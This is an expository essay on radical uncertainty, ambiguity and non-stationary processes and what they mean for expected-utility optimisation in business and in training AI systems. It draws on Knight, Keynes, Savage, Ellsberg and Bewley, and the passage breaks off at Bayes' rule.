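# Radical uncertainty and non-stationary processes: the limits of calculated decisions in AI systems

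## What calculating the best decision requires

Radical uncertainty is uncertainty that the available evidence can neither resolve nor turn into a well-founded probability distribution, often because nobody can list everything that might happen. A non-stationary process is one whose probabilities change over time, so the frequencies in last year's records may not hold next year. Both matter for analytic optimisation, the method of computing which action scores best under a model of the outcomes. People use this method to set stock levels and insurance premiums. Engineers also use it, less visibly, to produce learned systems, which are AI systems whose behaviour is fitted to data or to reward instead of written by hand.

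The method is older than computers. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook by Hardt and Recht, recounts how the astronomer Edmund Halley studied records of births and deaths from Breslau, now Wrocław, in 1693. William III of England was then raising money for a war by selling life annuities, contracts that pay a fixed sum each year until the buyer dies, at fourteen times the yearly payment. On Halley's figures, a person of twenty had about one chance in a hundred of dying within the year and a person of seventy about one in thirteen, so the king's price was too low for the young and too high for the old. Halley proposed adding up the payments that a buyer of a given age could expect to collect, discounting each for the wait. He had a list of possible outcomes (the buyer dies this year, or next year, and so on), with a probability and a value for each.

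### Acts, states and outcomes

Decision theorists have a standard vocabulary for such problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces it with a walker deciding whether to bring an umbrella. An act is something she can do, here taking the umbrella or leaving it. A state is a condition of the world that she does not control and that affects how things turn out, here rain or no rain. An outcome is the result of an act and a state together, such as being dry but encumbered. The acts, states and outcomes must each cover every possibility without overlapping, so that exactly one of each occurs.

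Two sets of numbers go on top. A probability measures how likely each state is. Many theorists read it as a degree of belief, others as a physical chance or as the confidence that the evidence warrants, and the arithmetic works the same way on any of these readings. A utility measures how much the walker prefers each outcome. The expected utility of an act is then the average of its utilities, weighted by probability:

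EU(act) = sum over all states of P(state) × U(outcome of the act in that state)

Suppose a walker is deciding whether to take an umbrella, and the probability of rain is 0.6. She assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry with free hands, 5 to staying dry while carrying the umbrella, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, because the outcome is the same whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Expected utility theory ranks acts by these values, so she should take the umbrella.

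The size of the utilities matters as well as their order. If the three numbers are 4, 2 and 8, her ranking of the outcomes stays the same, but leaving the umbrella now scores 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so leaving it becomes the better choice. A utility scale therefore has to express how much better one outcome is than another. Most people would need some thought to report this about their own preferences.

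### How many sandwiches to order

Outcomes of business decisions can often be measured in money. Consider a shop that buys sandwiches each morning at $2, sells them at $5 and throws away whatever is left at closing time. From long experience, the owner knows that demand will be 10 sandwiches with probability 0.2, 11 with probability 0.3, 12 with probability 0.3 and 13 with probability 0.2. The acts are the possible orders, the states are the levels of demand, and the outcome in each cell is the day's profit in dollars.

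| Order | Demand 10 (0.2) | Demand 11 (0.3) | Demand 12 (0.3) | Demand 13 (0.2) | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30.00 |
| 11 | 28 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 32.00 |
| 12 | 26 | 31 | 36 | 36 | 32.50 |
| 13 | 24 | 29 | 34 | 39 | 31.50 |

The best order is 12 sandwiches. The twelfth sells on half of all days, so on average it brings in 0.5 × $3 and loses 0.5 × $2, a gain of 50 cents. A thirteenth would sell on only one day in five and lose a dollar on average.

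Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after the seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Besbes and Mouchtaki (2021) give the general solution in *How Big Should Your Data Really Be?* Let b be the cost of each unit of unmet demand (here $3 in lost profit) and h the cost of each unsold unit (here $2). The best order is the smallest quantity that covers demand with probability at least b/(b + h), which is 0.6 for the shop. Eleven sandwiches cover demand on only 50% of days and twelve on 80%, so the best order is twelve, as in the table. If sandwiches cost the shop 50 cents each, the threshold would rise to 0.9 and the best order to 13.

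### When there are only records to go on

Few owners know the probabilities, so they have to treat their record of past sales as evidence about whatever produced those sales. Statisticians call that source the data-generating process and describe it as a probability law over sequences of observations. For the shop, it covers everything that brings customers to the counter, including the weather, the offices nearby and the habits of the people who work in them.

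The simplest assumption about such a process is that its observations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Repeated rolls of one die are i.i.d. because no roll affects another and the probability of each number stays the same. Daily temperatures fail both conditions, because hot days tend to follow hot days and temperatures in July are distributed differently from those in January.

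An owner who makes that assumption can skip the probabilities and pick the order that would have earned the most, on average, over the recorded days. Besbes and Mouchtaki use the rule's usual name, sample average approximation. Suppose the record covers ten days, with demand of 10 on three of them, 11 on four, 12 on two and 13 on one. An order of 11 would have earned $31.50 a day and an order of 12 only $31.00, so the owner orders 11. Although the arithmetic is right, the sample happened to contain too many slow days, so this order earns 50 cents a day less than the best one if the true probabilities are those in the table.

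Besbes and Mouchtaki measured how large such errors can get. They defined regret as the gap between the rule's expected cost and that of an imaginary decision-maker who knows the distribution, as a share of that decision-maker's cost. They then searched over every demand distribution with a finite average for the one on which the rule does worst. The worst-case regret is 26.8% with 20 past observations and 8.1% with 100. For a threshold of 0.9, 71 observations are enough to guarantee a regret of 10% or less, whereas the best earlier analysis required 29,762. A more sophisticated rule needs 50 observations for the same guarantee.

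These numbers are encouraging for anyone who wants to decide from data, and they hold for almost any distribution of demand. But they depend on the past observations being independent draws from one distribution, and on tomorrow's demand coming from that distribution too.

### Training as the same calculation

Engineers who train a learned system make the shop owner's choice on a larger scale. They start from a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each possible error. In classification, the simplest case, the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. They want to minimise the risk, which is the expected loss over all the cases the process might produce. They cannot compute the risk because they do not know the process, so they minimise the average loss on the training examples, which von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, call the empirical risk.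 A classifier generalises well when its empirical risk is close to its risk.

In the terms of decision theory, the candidate classifiers are the acts, the cases that may turn up are the states, and a negative loss amounts to a reward, as Hardt and Recht note. One of their examples shows how much losses and rewards affect a prediction. A detector looks for a signal that is present in one in a million cases. A false alarm has a loss of 100, a correct alarm has a reward of 1,000,000, and staying silent has neither. The best detector raises the alarm whenever the probability of a signal, given the measurement, exceeds roughly one in ten thousand, even though nearly all its alarms near that threshold will be false.

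Large language models fit the same description. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, write out the objective for each stage of training. The model learns from general text in pretraining, from curated text in midtraining, and from demonstrations of how to respond to instructions in supervised fine-tuning. All three stages minimise the same loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the text that came next. The loss is about 0.7 if the model gave the right word a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss.

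Reinforcement learning, the usual last stage, trains the model on its own answers instead of fixed text. The model receives a prompt, produces an answer and gets a reward, for instance 1 if a checker accepts the answer and 0 if not. The objective is the expected reward over prompts and answers, which with 1-or-0 rewards is the model's average success rate. Song and colleagues show that several versions of reinforcement learning can take the same form as the earlier stages, with the model fitting its own successful answers as if they were training text.

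None of this requires the finished system to weigh probabilities and utilities when it runs. According to the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory*, expected utility is a standard for assessing the results of a decision procedure, not a description of how anyone reasons, and a rational agent need only act as if it were maximising expected utility. In a learned system, most of the optimising happened during training, on past cases, and users then apply the result to new ones.

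### Five conditions

The shop's order, Halley's annuity price and the trained model all depend on the same five conditions. The rest of the text discusses the first four.

1. The decision-maker can list the acts and the outcomes. The shop's table has four columns. A day on which a coach party of forty stops outside has no column, and no amount of care with the other four will bring it into the sum. A classifier has its list too: if its categories are car, chair and cow, one of those three will be its answer to every picture. Leonard Savage, the statistician behind the modern form of expected utility theory, held that the theory was properly at home only in a small world, where, as *Making decisions in large worlds* explains his phrase, it is always feasible to look before one leaps.

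2. The decision-maker knows the probabilities or can estimate them from data. Estimation takes enough observations, and it also takes observations that represent the whole. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf contrast two cases. A large collection of digits handwritten by many people is, near enough, an independent sample of all handwritten digits. In drug discovery, laboratory tests are expensive and chemists choose carefully which compounds to put through them, so the compounds with known results are not a random draw from anything. The same learning algorithm will run on both sets of data. Its average loss estimates the risk on new cases only for the digits.

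3. The process in use is the one that produced the data. Standard learning theory makes no assumption about what the distribution looks like, which is a large part of its appeal, but it has no variable for time and takes the distribution to be fixed. (Stationarity, a related and more general property, allows observations to depend on one another as long as the law of the whole sequence does not depend on the date.) Halley's deaths happened in Breslau and the king was selling annuities in England, so the prices are right if people in the two places died at the same rates. The condition also limits how much data a decision-maker can use. Besbes and Mouchtaki observe that a year of weekly sales is only a few dozen observations. For a threshold of 0.9, bringing the worst-case regret down to 5% takes 210 of them, about four years' worth, and demand has to have stayed the same for all four.

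4. Acting does not alter the process, except in ways that the model represents. The shop's table uses one row of probabilities for every order, which makes sense only if the number of sandwiches on the shelf has no influence on how many people come in. If a full shelf attracted customers, each order would need its own probabilities. That is a manageable complication when someone knows how the influence works. As Hardt and Recht explain, a model can specify how each action changes the state of the world, and a technique from the 1950s called dynamic programming can then compute a whole plan of action; engineers use it to land rockets. Effects that the model omits are another matter, since the calculation treats them as if they were zero.

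5. The objective is the right one. This condition concerns what people want and not what the world will do, and it would remain even if the other four held perfectly. The shop's table counts every dollar as equally valuable, which might suit a chain of shops better than an owner who cannot pay the rent after a bad week. Suppose that owner judges each order by its average profit on the worst fifth of days. Those are the days with 10 customers, and the best order drops from 12 to 10, with no change in the data or the probabilities.

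The choice of objective affects how much data a good decision requires. Besbes and Rieger (2026), in *Beyond Expected Profit*, studied newsvendors who care about their worst results, counting both bad luck in the sample and bad luck in later demand. Halving the worst-case regret of the best rules takes four times as much data when the objective is expected profit, but sixteen times as much under this more cautious objective. Sample average approximation works well for expected profit, but under the cautious objective its regret can stay above zero however much data it has, because on some demand distributions its order keeps switching between two extremes from one sample to the next. The rules that reach the best possible rate average several neighbouring values from the sorted data instead of relying on one. For language models, the objective is often itself a stand-in for what developers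 want. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage where developers use feedback to bring a model closer to human values and preferences. The quality of that feedback then limits how closely the model can match them.

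## Risk, ambiguity and radical uncertainty

The table for the sandwich shop listed every possible level of demand and the probability of each. Economists call this situation risk. An owner who knew the possible levels but not their probabilities would face ambiguity, and one who could not list all the levels would face radical uncertainty.

| | Complete list of outcomes | Well-founded probabilities | Example |
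|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Yes | Yes | The shop's table |
| Ambiguity | Yes | No | An urn with a hidden mix of colours |
| Radical uncertainty | Often not | No, and no available evidence would supply them | The effects of a technology that nobody has thought of |

The three terms come from authors who wrote decades apart and for different purposes, and who do not always agree on how the terms differ.

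### Knight's die, fire and factory

The American economist Frank Knight wanted to explain why firms make profits, since under perfect competition rivals should bid costs up and prices down until nothing is left for the owner. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he argued that profit arises because business owners agree their costs in advance and sell the product later, at a price they can only anticipate.

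On Knight's account, profit requires an uncertainty that nobody can convert into a steady proportion of cases. Change alone is not enough, because if prices changed by laws that everybody knew, owners would allow for the changes beforehand. Chance alone is not enough either. Some of a champagne maker's bottles always burst, but the proportion hardly varies, so the maker treats the loss as a cost like any other and passes it on to customers. To isolate the uncertainty that profit requires, Knight sorted probabilities by how people arrive at them.

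An a priori probability comes from reasoning alone. Anyone who knows that a die is perfect can work out that the chance of rolling a six is one in six, and Knight thought it would be ridiculous to throw the die a few hundred thousand times to check. Probabilities of this kind almost never arise in business.

A statistical probability comes from counting past cases. Nobody can deduce how many buildings in a town will burn down next year, but an insurer can estimate the number by grouping similar buildings and counting how many burned in the past. The estimate depends on how well the buildings are grouped, since no two are as alike as two throws of a die. The insurer must also assume that past proportions will hold in the future.

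People rely on estimates when there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". Knight's example is a manufacturer who is thinking of expanding his factory. He can put figures on some of the factors, but the decision is so nearly unique that he has no set of similar decisions from which to calculate a success rate. He still forms an estimate, and he also judges how far to trust it. Knight insisted that these are separate judgments, and that the manufacturer's decision will depend as much on his confidence in the estimate as on how favourable it is.

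In his next chapter, Knight gave the name "risk" to uncertainties that people can measure, by calculation or by counting, and kept "uncertainty" for the rest. He did not think the line between them was sharp. Life insurers came closest to the calculable odds of a die, because age, occupation and a medical examination let them group very similar people. Fire insurers had defined thousands of classes of building and still needed judgment. At the other extreme, underwriters at Lloyd's of London would insure businesses against the postponement of a royal coronation, which Knight described as almost pure guesswork.

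### Probabilities without numbers

In the same year, the British economist John Maynard Keynes published *A Treatise on Probability*. He took a probability to be the degree of belief that a body of evidence makes rational. Most earlier writers had assumed that every such degree has a number, but Keynes thought that only some do. Evidence may show that one conclusion is more probable than another without showing by how much, and sometimes it does not even show which is more probable. He imagined someone setting out for a walk when the barometer is high, a sign of fair weather, but the clouds are black, a sign of rain. He saw no reason to think there is always a right way to weigh such signs against each other.

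Sixteen years later, Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, applied a similar idea to investment. In his sense of the word, roulette is not uncertain, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. He saw "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" for the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, or the position of wealthy people in the society of 1970.

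The price of copper twenty years ahead is hard to classify by whether its possible outcomes can be listed. Every possible price is a number above zero, so in one sense the list is complete. But the price depends on wars, new uses and new substitutes, and nobody can list those. It therefore belongs under radical uncertainty, even though it is a well-defined quantity.

Keynes argued that investors still have to act, so they behave as if they had done the calculation, relying on three conventions. They treat the present as a better guide to the future than past experience would justify, which amounts to assuming that the process behind the data will stay the same. They also assume that current prices correctly summarise future prospects, and they copy what other people do. Because these conventions have so little basis, Keynes expected them to collapse suddenly.

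### Resolvable and radical uncertainty

In their book *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the British economists John Kay and Mervyn King replaced Knight's terms with "resolvable" and "radical" uncertainty. Uncertainty is resolvable if a person can remove it by looking something up, such as the capital of Pennsylvania, or can represent it by a known probability distribution, such as the spin of a roulette wheel. It is radical if neither is possible. Kay adds in an article about the book, also titled *Radical Uncertainty*, that a usable distribution exists when the outcomes come from a stationary process or an ergodic one, which is roughly a process whose probabilities can be learned from a long enough record.

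The book also borrows a distinction from intelligence work, between puzzles and mysteries, which was drawn by Gregory Treverton, a former chairman of the US National Intelligence Council. A puzzle, such as the number of missiles in a foreign government's arsenal, has a definite answer that the right information would supply. A mystery, such as what that government will want in ten years, has no definite answer to find, either because the question is vague or because the answer depends on what people have yet to do.

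Kay and King place most of life between two extremes: rare events that a probability distribution covers, such as a long losing streak at roulette, and events that nobody could have imagined beforehand. Kay puts the coronavirus pandemic in the middle. Many people had expected a pandemic, and he and King had written that one would come from a virus that did not yet exist, but he thinks it makes no sense to ask how probable an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019 was. Most planners do not need to answer so narrow a question. A health ministry could estimate a rough yearly rate by counting the pandemics of the past century. But the count would be small and would come partly from decades when people travelled much less, so the estimate's usefulness depends on how much the process has changed.

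Kay and King's category of radical uncertainty is wider than the bottom row of the table. They list ambiguity among its dimensions, along with vagueness, ignorance and ill-defined problems. Ambiguity is worth keeping separate because it can occur in a problem that is otherwise completely specified.

### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, described such a problem in his 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in a proportion the player does not know. Before drawing one ball, the player chooses between bets A and B, and then between bets C and D.

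| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. Each choice seems sensible, since it picks the bet whose chance of winning is clear. Suppose, though, that the player has some probability for each colour, and call these r, b and y. Let u be the utility of $100, and set the utility of winning nothing at zero. The expected utilities are then:

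EU(A) = r × u  
EU(B) = b × u  
EU(C) = (r + y) × u  
EU(D) = (b + y) × u

Preferring A to B requires r × u > b × u, so r must be greater than b. Preferring D to C requires (b + y) × u > (r + y) × u. The y cancels, so b must be greater than r. No pair of numbers satisfies both conditions. The result does not depend on how much the player values $100 or how much she dislikes risk, because u drops out.

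The two choices conflict with expected utility theory because y cancels out. A yellow ball pays the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so it gives no reason to prefer either bet within a pair. Without it, the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D. Someone who considers all 61 possible mixtures equally likely will think black as likely as red and will have no preference within either pair. Knight had discussed a similar urn forty years earlier and supposed that a man who knew only that it held red and black balls would have to bet as if the chances were equal, but Ellsberg's players do not bet that way.

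Some players may prefer A to B because they suspect a trick and fear that the urn holds very few black balls. But few black balls would mean many yellow ones, which would make C the better bet in the second pair, so no single suspicion about the contents explains both choices. There is stronger evidence that the preference depends on how the experimenter presents the bets. Craig Fox and Amos Tversky reported in 1995 that it appears when people compare a vague bet with a clear one, but not when they consider the vague bet alone. This finding bears on how people think about ambiguity but does not change the algebra.

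A bet on the urn involves ambiguity but not radical uncertainty. The player knows the three colours, the prize for each, and that the probability of black is one of 61 values from 0 to 60/90. She could find out which by counting the balls. The bet would involve radical uncertainty if strangers might have added other objects to the urn, and there were no list of those objects and no rule for what they pay.

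### Savage's small worlds

Ellsberg named Savage in his title because Savage had proposed axioms for consistent choice from which a person's probabilities and utilities can both be derived. The urn is a small world in Savage's sense, so the choices people usually make about it count against the axioms in the kind of setting where he thought they applied best.

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage illustrated a small world with a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. She can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Because the egg is either good or rotten, these three acts have six possible outcomes, and she can compare them all before acting. Savage described this approach with the proverb about looking before leaping, and contrasted it with the one about crossing a bridge when one comes to it.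 Taken to its limit, looking before leaping would mean choosing one fully detailed plan for the rest of one's life, in view of everything that might happen. He called that ridiculous, and thought that even a picnic or a game of chess was too complex to plan this way.

A decision-maker cannot consider every possible outcome of a chess game or a picnic, but for different reasons. The rules of chess determine every possible game, so a complete list of outcomes exists but is too long for anyone to go through. No rules determine what can happen at a picnic, so there is no such list. More computing power helps with chess but does not by itself produce the list missing for the picnic. In the terms used here, chess is a small world despite its enormous number of possible games, while a picnic belongs to a large world.

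Savage saw that an apparently certain outcome may depend on further choices and events. In his example, a man chooses between buying a sedan, buying a convertible and keeping his $1,000. The value of the $1,000 to him depends on what he will do with it and what will happen then, so keeping the money is itself an act with uncertain outcomes. People make such problems manageable by stopping the analysis somewhere, which leaves a simplified problem that Savage called a "small world". He could offer no criteria for where to stop, and believed that choosing a suitable small world was a matter of judgment and experience. His theory is a method for choosing consistently once someone has specified the available acts, the possible states of the world and the outcomes.

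### A drug, a raid and an invention

The side effects of a new drug can involve risk, ambiguity and radical uncertainty at once. If a tenth of the patients in a large trial feel sick, doctors can treat nausea as a risk and tell the next patient the odds. Suppose the researchers also watched for liver failure and saw no case among 3,000 patients. If the true rate were one in 1,000, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none (0.999^3000). The trial therefore gives a rough upper limit on the rate but not the rate itself, which leaves ambiguity. Radical uncertainty covers the harms that nobody thought to look for. The makers of thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in 1957, had not tested it for harm to unborn children. Doctors made the connection in 1961 and could then count cases. Uncertainty about a drug can thus move from one category to another as people learn, so a classification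 holds only for a given person at a given date.

Kay and King's best-known case is the American raid of May 2011 on a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where intelligence officers believed Osama bin Laden was living. Their estimates of the probability that he was there ranged from about 30% to 95%, and President Obama said it was fifty-fifty. Kay and King think he meant that he did not know and had to decide anyway, not that he had calculated a probability of 0.5.

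Whether bin Laden was in the compound was a puzzle, with two possible answers and a fact that settled it. Judged strictly by whether the possible outcomes could be listed, it was therefore a case of ambiguity. Under Kay and King's definition it was radical uncertainty, because nobody could look up the answer before the decision and there was no set of similar compounds from which to calculate a frequency. Knight's work suggests a partial solution. He noticed that when situations are too different to group, one can sometimes group the same person's judgments instead and see how often they turn out right. An officer who had said "80%" on fifty earlier occasions, and had been right on forty of them, would have given the president something close to a statistical probability. The raid's effect on relations with Pakistan was a mystery on any definition.

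Whether a technology that does not exist yet is a case of radical uncertainty depends on the technology. Engineers have worked for decades on nuclear fusion power stations. They can describe what such a station would do, but they disagree about when it will come and what it will cost. Kay's example of something unimaginable beforehand is the wheel. To put the wheel on a list of future inventions, somebody would have had to think of it, which is most of the work of inventing it. A planner could add a column headed "something else" to a decision table and guess its probability, but she would have no idea what utilities to enter there.

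### What Knight meant

Economists have long disagreed about which of these conditions Knight had in mind. On the usual reading, people can assign probabilities under risk but not under uncertainty. That reading made the distinction easy to dismiss. *De Finetti on Uncertainty* explains that followers of the betting view of probability hold that the odds a person would accept on any event reveal her probability for it. Kay quotes Milton Friedman rejecting Knight's distinction because we may treat people as if they had a numerical probability for every conceivable event.

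LeRoy and Singell (1987), in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, argued that Knight would have agreed with Friedman that people always act as if they had probabilities. In their view, Knight used "uncertainty" to mean situations in which insurance markets collapse, either through moral hazard, where people take less care because somebody else will bear the loss, or through adverse selection, where the people most likely to claim are the keenest to buy.

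Parts of Knight's book support LeRoy and Singell's reading. Knight wrote that in a single case it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable, and that a businessman does put a figure on his confidence. He also observed that the premiums for the strangest policies cover the losses, and concluded that uniqueness alone does not explain why insurers refuse ordinary business risks. A manufacturer insured against his own bad decisions would have little reason to avoid them. Yet in the same chapter Knight described the typical business risk as "uninsurable (because unmeasurable and this because unclassifiable)", which means that insurance fails because the risk cannot be measured. Kay regards LeRoy and Singell's reading as a rewriting of history.

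Langlois and Cosgel (1993), in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, agree that Knight allowed for subjective probabilities. But they argue that, for Knight, people must work out the possible outcomes before they can attach probabilities to them, and that working out the outcomes takes judgment rather than calculation. Fire insurance works because both sides accept the categories "house burns down" and "house doesn't burn down". Models of adverse selection also assume shared categories. In the standard model, sellers of used cars know which cars are bad and buyers do not, but everyone agrees on what a bad car is. A market can therefore suffer from both moral hazard and adverse selection, the problems LeRoy and Singell discuss, without containing uncertainty in Knight's sense.

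Townsend, Hunt and Rady (2024), in *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning*, find from Knight's drafts, letters and student notes that he rejected the theory that uncertainty is only ignorance of causes that have already fixed the future. His former supervisor, Allyn Young, wrote on a late draft that he was glad Knight had "come around" on this point, and drew an arrow to the words "real indeterminism". Townsend and colleagues conclude that Knight believed that the future is partly open and that nobody can know the set of possibilities under true uncertainty, in part because entrepreneurs change it by what they do.

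There is good evidence that Knight believed in an open future, but it is less clear that he based his idea of uncertainty on that belief. His published discussion of indeterminism is mostly about coins and dice, where the probabilities are clearest. He also wrote that any lack of consistency in the cosmos "may be ignored", because the world is knowable so far beyond people's power to deal with it. In his list of the sources of uncertainty in business, events so revolutionary that no one expected them appear as a possible sixth item, added "for completeness". That would be an odd place for them if unforeseeable possibilities were central to his idea of uncertainty. Some of the difficulty may lie in Knight's book itself. According to Bhide, in *Uncertainty and Enterprise*, Knight's student George Stigler thought that Knight's treatment of uncertainty in the book lacked substantive structure.

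On LeRoy and Singell's reading, the manufacturer can calculate the expected utility of enlarging his factory, and the only difficulty is that he cannot buy insurance against being wrong. He cannot yet make that calculation on Langlois and Cosgel's reading, because he must first use his judgment to decide which possible states of the world to consider.

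## Whether every uncertainty can be given a probability

Friedman's objection to Knight rests on a Bayesian argument. Bayesians hold that a rational person has a degree of belief, or credence, in every proposition she considers, that her credences obey the rules of probability, and that she revises them by the same rules as evidence comes in. If they are right, the manufacturer considering expanding his factory has a probability of success to work with even without statistics.

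Their argument has four steps. People have to act, and doing nothing counts as acting because it also has consequences. Acting amounts to betting, since a manufacturer who builds risks his money on future demand and one who doesn't risks missing the profit he might have made. If someone's betting odds break the rules of probability, an opponent can take money from her whatever happens. A rational person would not accept a certain loss, so she must act as if she had probabilities.

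### The sure loss

The third step is a mathematical argument called the Dutch book argument (a book is a bookmaker's set of bets). It goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s.

Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. A ticket on a colour pays $1 if the player draws that colour. She names a fair price for each ticket, one at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell it. She knows that two-thirds of the balls are black or yellow, so she prices a ticket that pays on either colour at 67 cents. But she is wary of the unknown mix, so she prices a ticket on black alone and a ticket on yellow alone at 20 cents each.

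An opponent buys a black ticket and a yellow ticket from her for 40 cents in total, and sells her the combined ticket for 67 cents. If the ball is black or yellow, she collects $1 on the combined ticket and pays $1 on one of the two she sold. If it is red, no ticket pays. She loses 27 cents in every case.

She can also lose money by raising her prices too far. If she values black and yellow at 40 cents each, the opponent reverses the trades and she loses 13 cents. She is safe only if the two separate prices add up to the price of the combined ticket, which is the addition rule of probability. An opponent can use similar trades against prices that violate the other rules. If her prices obey all the rules, she is safe from a guaranteed loss. When those prices are used as probabilities, every trade at those prices has an expected gain of zero, so no set of trades can lose money in every case.

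According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned the sure loss only in passing, and philosophers still disagree about what he meant to show and whether any version of the argument is sound. Few people meet an opponent like this one, and those who do can refuse to bet. Many defenders therefore argue that the player's mistake is to value the same prospect at 67 cents under one description and 40 cents under another, and that the lost money is only a symptom of it.

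### Surprises as a limit of the reasoner

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued in 2014 that "Knightian uncertainty" is a label for some ordinary limitations of a Bayesian with limited time, memory and imagination. She may fail at prediction because the true hypothesis never occurred to her. She may also fail at introspection because she cannot turn what she knows into an exact number. Soares thought neither failure requires a new kind of uncertainty.

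His example of prediction is whether there will be a cure for Alzheimer's disease in seventy years. Suppose a forecaster says 50%, but also expects something unforeseen to happen in the meantime. She can ask whether surprises would, on average, make a cure more or less likely, and adjust her estimate. If she has no reason to think either, she can stay at 50% while expecting her estimate to change a lot over the years. She can also give some probability to "something I haven't thought of". She has good reason to collect information and postpone commitments.

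As an example from introspection, Soares imagined being asked when a particular tyrannosaur was born. He could say with some confidence that it lived between 66 and 67 million years ago, but he could not honestly name the minute before which its birth was exactly 50% likely. But if something important depended on naming one, he would do best to give his best guess.

Soares accepted most of the practical advice that Knight's admirers give, such as leaving wide margins of error and expecting to be surprised. The average effect of events that nobody has imagined is difficult to estimate. A forecaster could use the record of how surprises affected earlier predictions about medicine as evidence. Without such a record, if she sees no reason to raise or lower her estimate, she is left with the number she started from.

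### Declining both sides of a bet

The player at the urn lost money because she named a single price at which she would either buy or sell. In real markets, people often ask more to sell something than they would pay to buy it. In *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, first circulated in 1986, Bewley (2002) built a theory of rational choice that allows this gap.

Savage's axioms include completeness, the assumption that a person either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Bewley dropped completeness and kept most of the other assumptions. He proved that if a person meets these, her preferences correspond to a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. She prefers one option to another only if its expected utility is higher under every distribution in the set. If each option has the higher expected utility under some of the distributions, she cannot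 rank them. Bewley also assumed inertia, meaning that she keeps to the status quo unless she prefers an alternative.

Suppose the player thinks the probability of black could be anything from 0.1 to 0.6. She will buy a black ticket for less than 10 cents, sell one for more than 60 cents, and do neither at any price in between. The probability of yellow then runs from about 0.07 to 0.57, so she will not sell a yellow ticket for less than 57 cents. To repeat his trick, the opponent would have to pay her at least $1.17 for the two separate tickets but would get only 67 cents back for the combined one.

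Her behaviour does not fit any single probability either. Declining both to buy and to sell at 30 cents would make sense if she thought the probability of black was exactly 0.3, but declining both at 40 cents would require a probability of exactly 0.4. She declines at both prices, so the claim that she must act as if she had one probability is false.

The usual objection is that someone with incomplete preferences is open to a money pump. If she chooses haphazardly between options she cannot rank, she might swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to get A back. Inertia prevents this when the offers are unexpected, because she gives up what she has only for something better under every distribution, and such improvements can never lead back to A. When she can foresee the offers, Bewley has her choose in advance a complete plan that no other plan beats under every distribution, and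 such a plan would not include a guaranteed loss.

Bewley thought his theory also explained why people bet so little. If two Bayesians with the same goals and information make different decisions, they must have different probabilities, and they should be willing to bet against each other. Yet disagreement is common, and betting is rare outside casinos and racetracks. On Bewley's theory, two people will bet on an event only if one person's lowest probability for it is above the other person's highest.

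Bewley's theory often fails to determine a choice, and he acknowledged that it leaves the choices in Ellsberg's experiment open. He also stated that inertia is consistent with rationality but not required by it. Many economists accept this limitation, and Hill (2018) notes that critics have questioned completeness both as psychology and as a standard of rationality. But inertia is most useful when the status quo is tolerable. A player who declines a bet keeps her money, but if a doctor declines to choose between two uncertain treatments for a patient who is getting worse, the patient will go on getting worse. Bewley shows that a rational person need not have a single probability for every event, but she still faces the consequences of what she does.

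### Consistent but unfounded

The Dutch book argument tests whether a person's prices are consistent with one another, not whether they match the contents of the urn. One player thinks every mix of black and yellow is equally likely and values a black ticket at 33 cents. Another is convinced, for no reason, that all sixty unknown balls are black, and values the ticket at 67 cents. Both are coherent, meaning nobody can guarantee that either of them loses money. If the urn holds ten black balls, a black ticket is worth about 11 cents, so the first player overpays by 22 cents a ticket on average and the second by 56.

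Bayesians usually answer that evidence will correct a poor starting point. It will for the urn, if the players can draw many times and have not ruled out the true mix. It is harder to see what would correct a credence about a one-time event. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report that many writers, including Keynes, have doubted that unique events can have probabilities. They report that others reply that every event is unique in some way, so its probability depends on which events one counts as similar.

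That reply makes Keynes's European war less exceptional, but it raises the problem of how to group past cases. An analyst in 1937 could have counted wars per decade since 1815, wars that followed an arms race, or wars that involved a dictatorship, and each count would have suggested a different probability. Coherence does not help her choose among them. A well-founded probability needs evidence that one grouping predicts better than another, and for some questions there is very little such evidence.

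### A probability for "something else"

Soares's suggestion of setting aside some credence for the unforeseen has a long history in philosophy, where writers call the extra possibility a catch-all hypothesis. It lets a person admit that her list may be incomplete without breaking any rule of probability. The trouble begins when new evidence arrives. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E:

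P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E)

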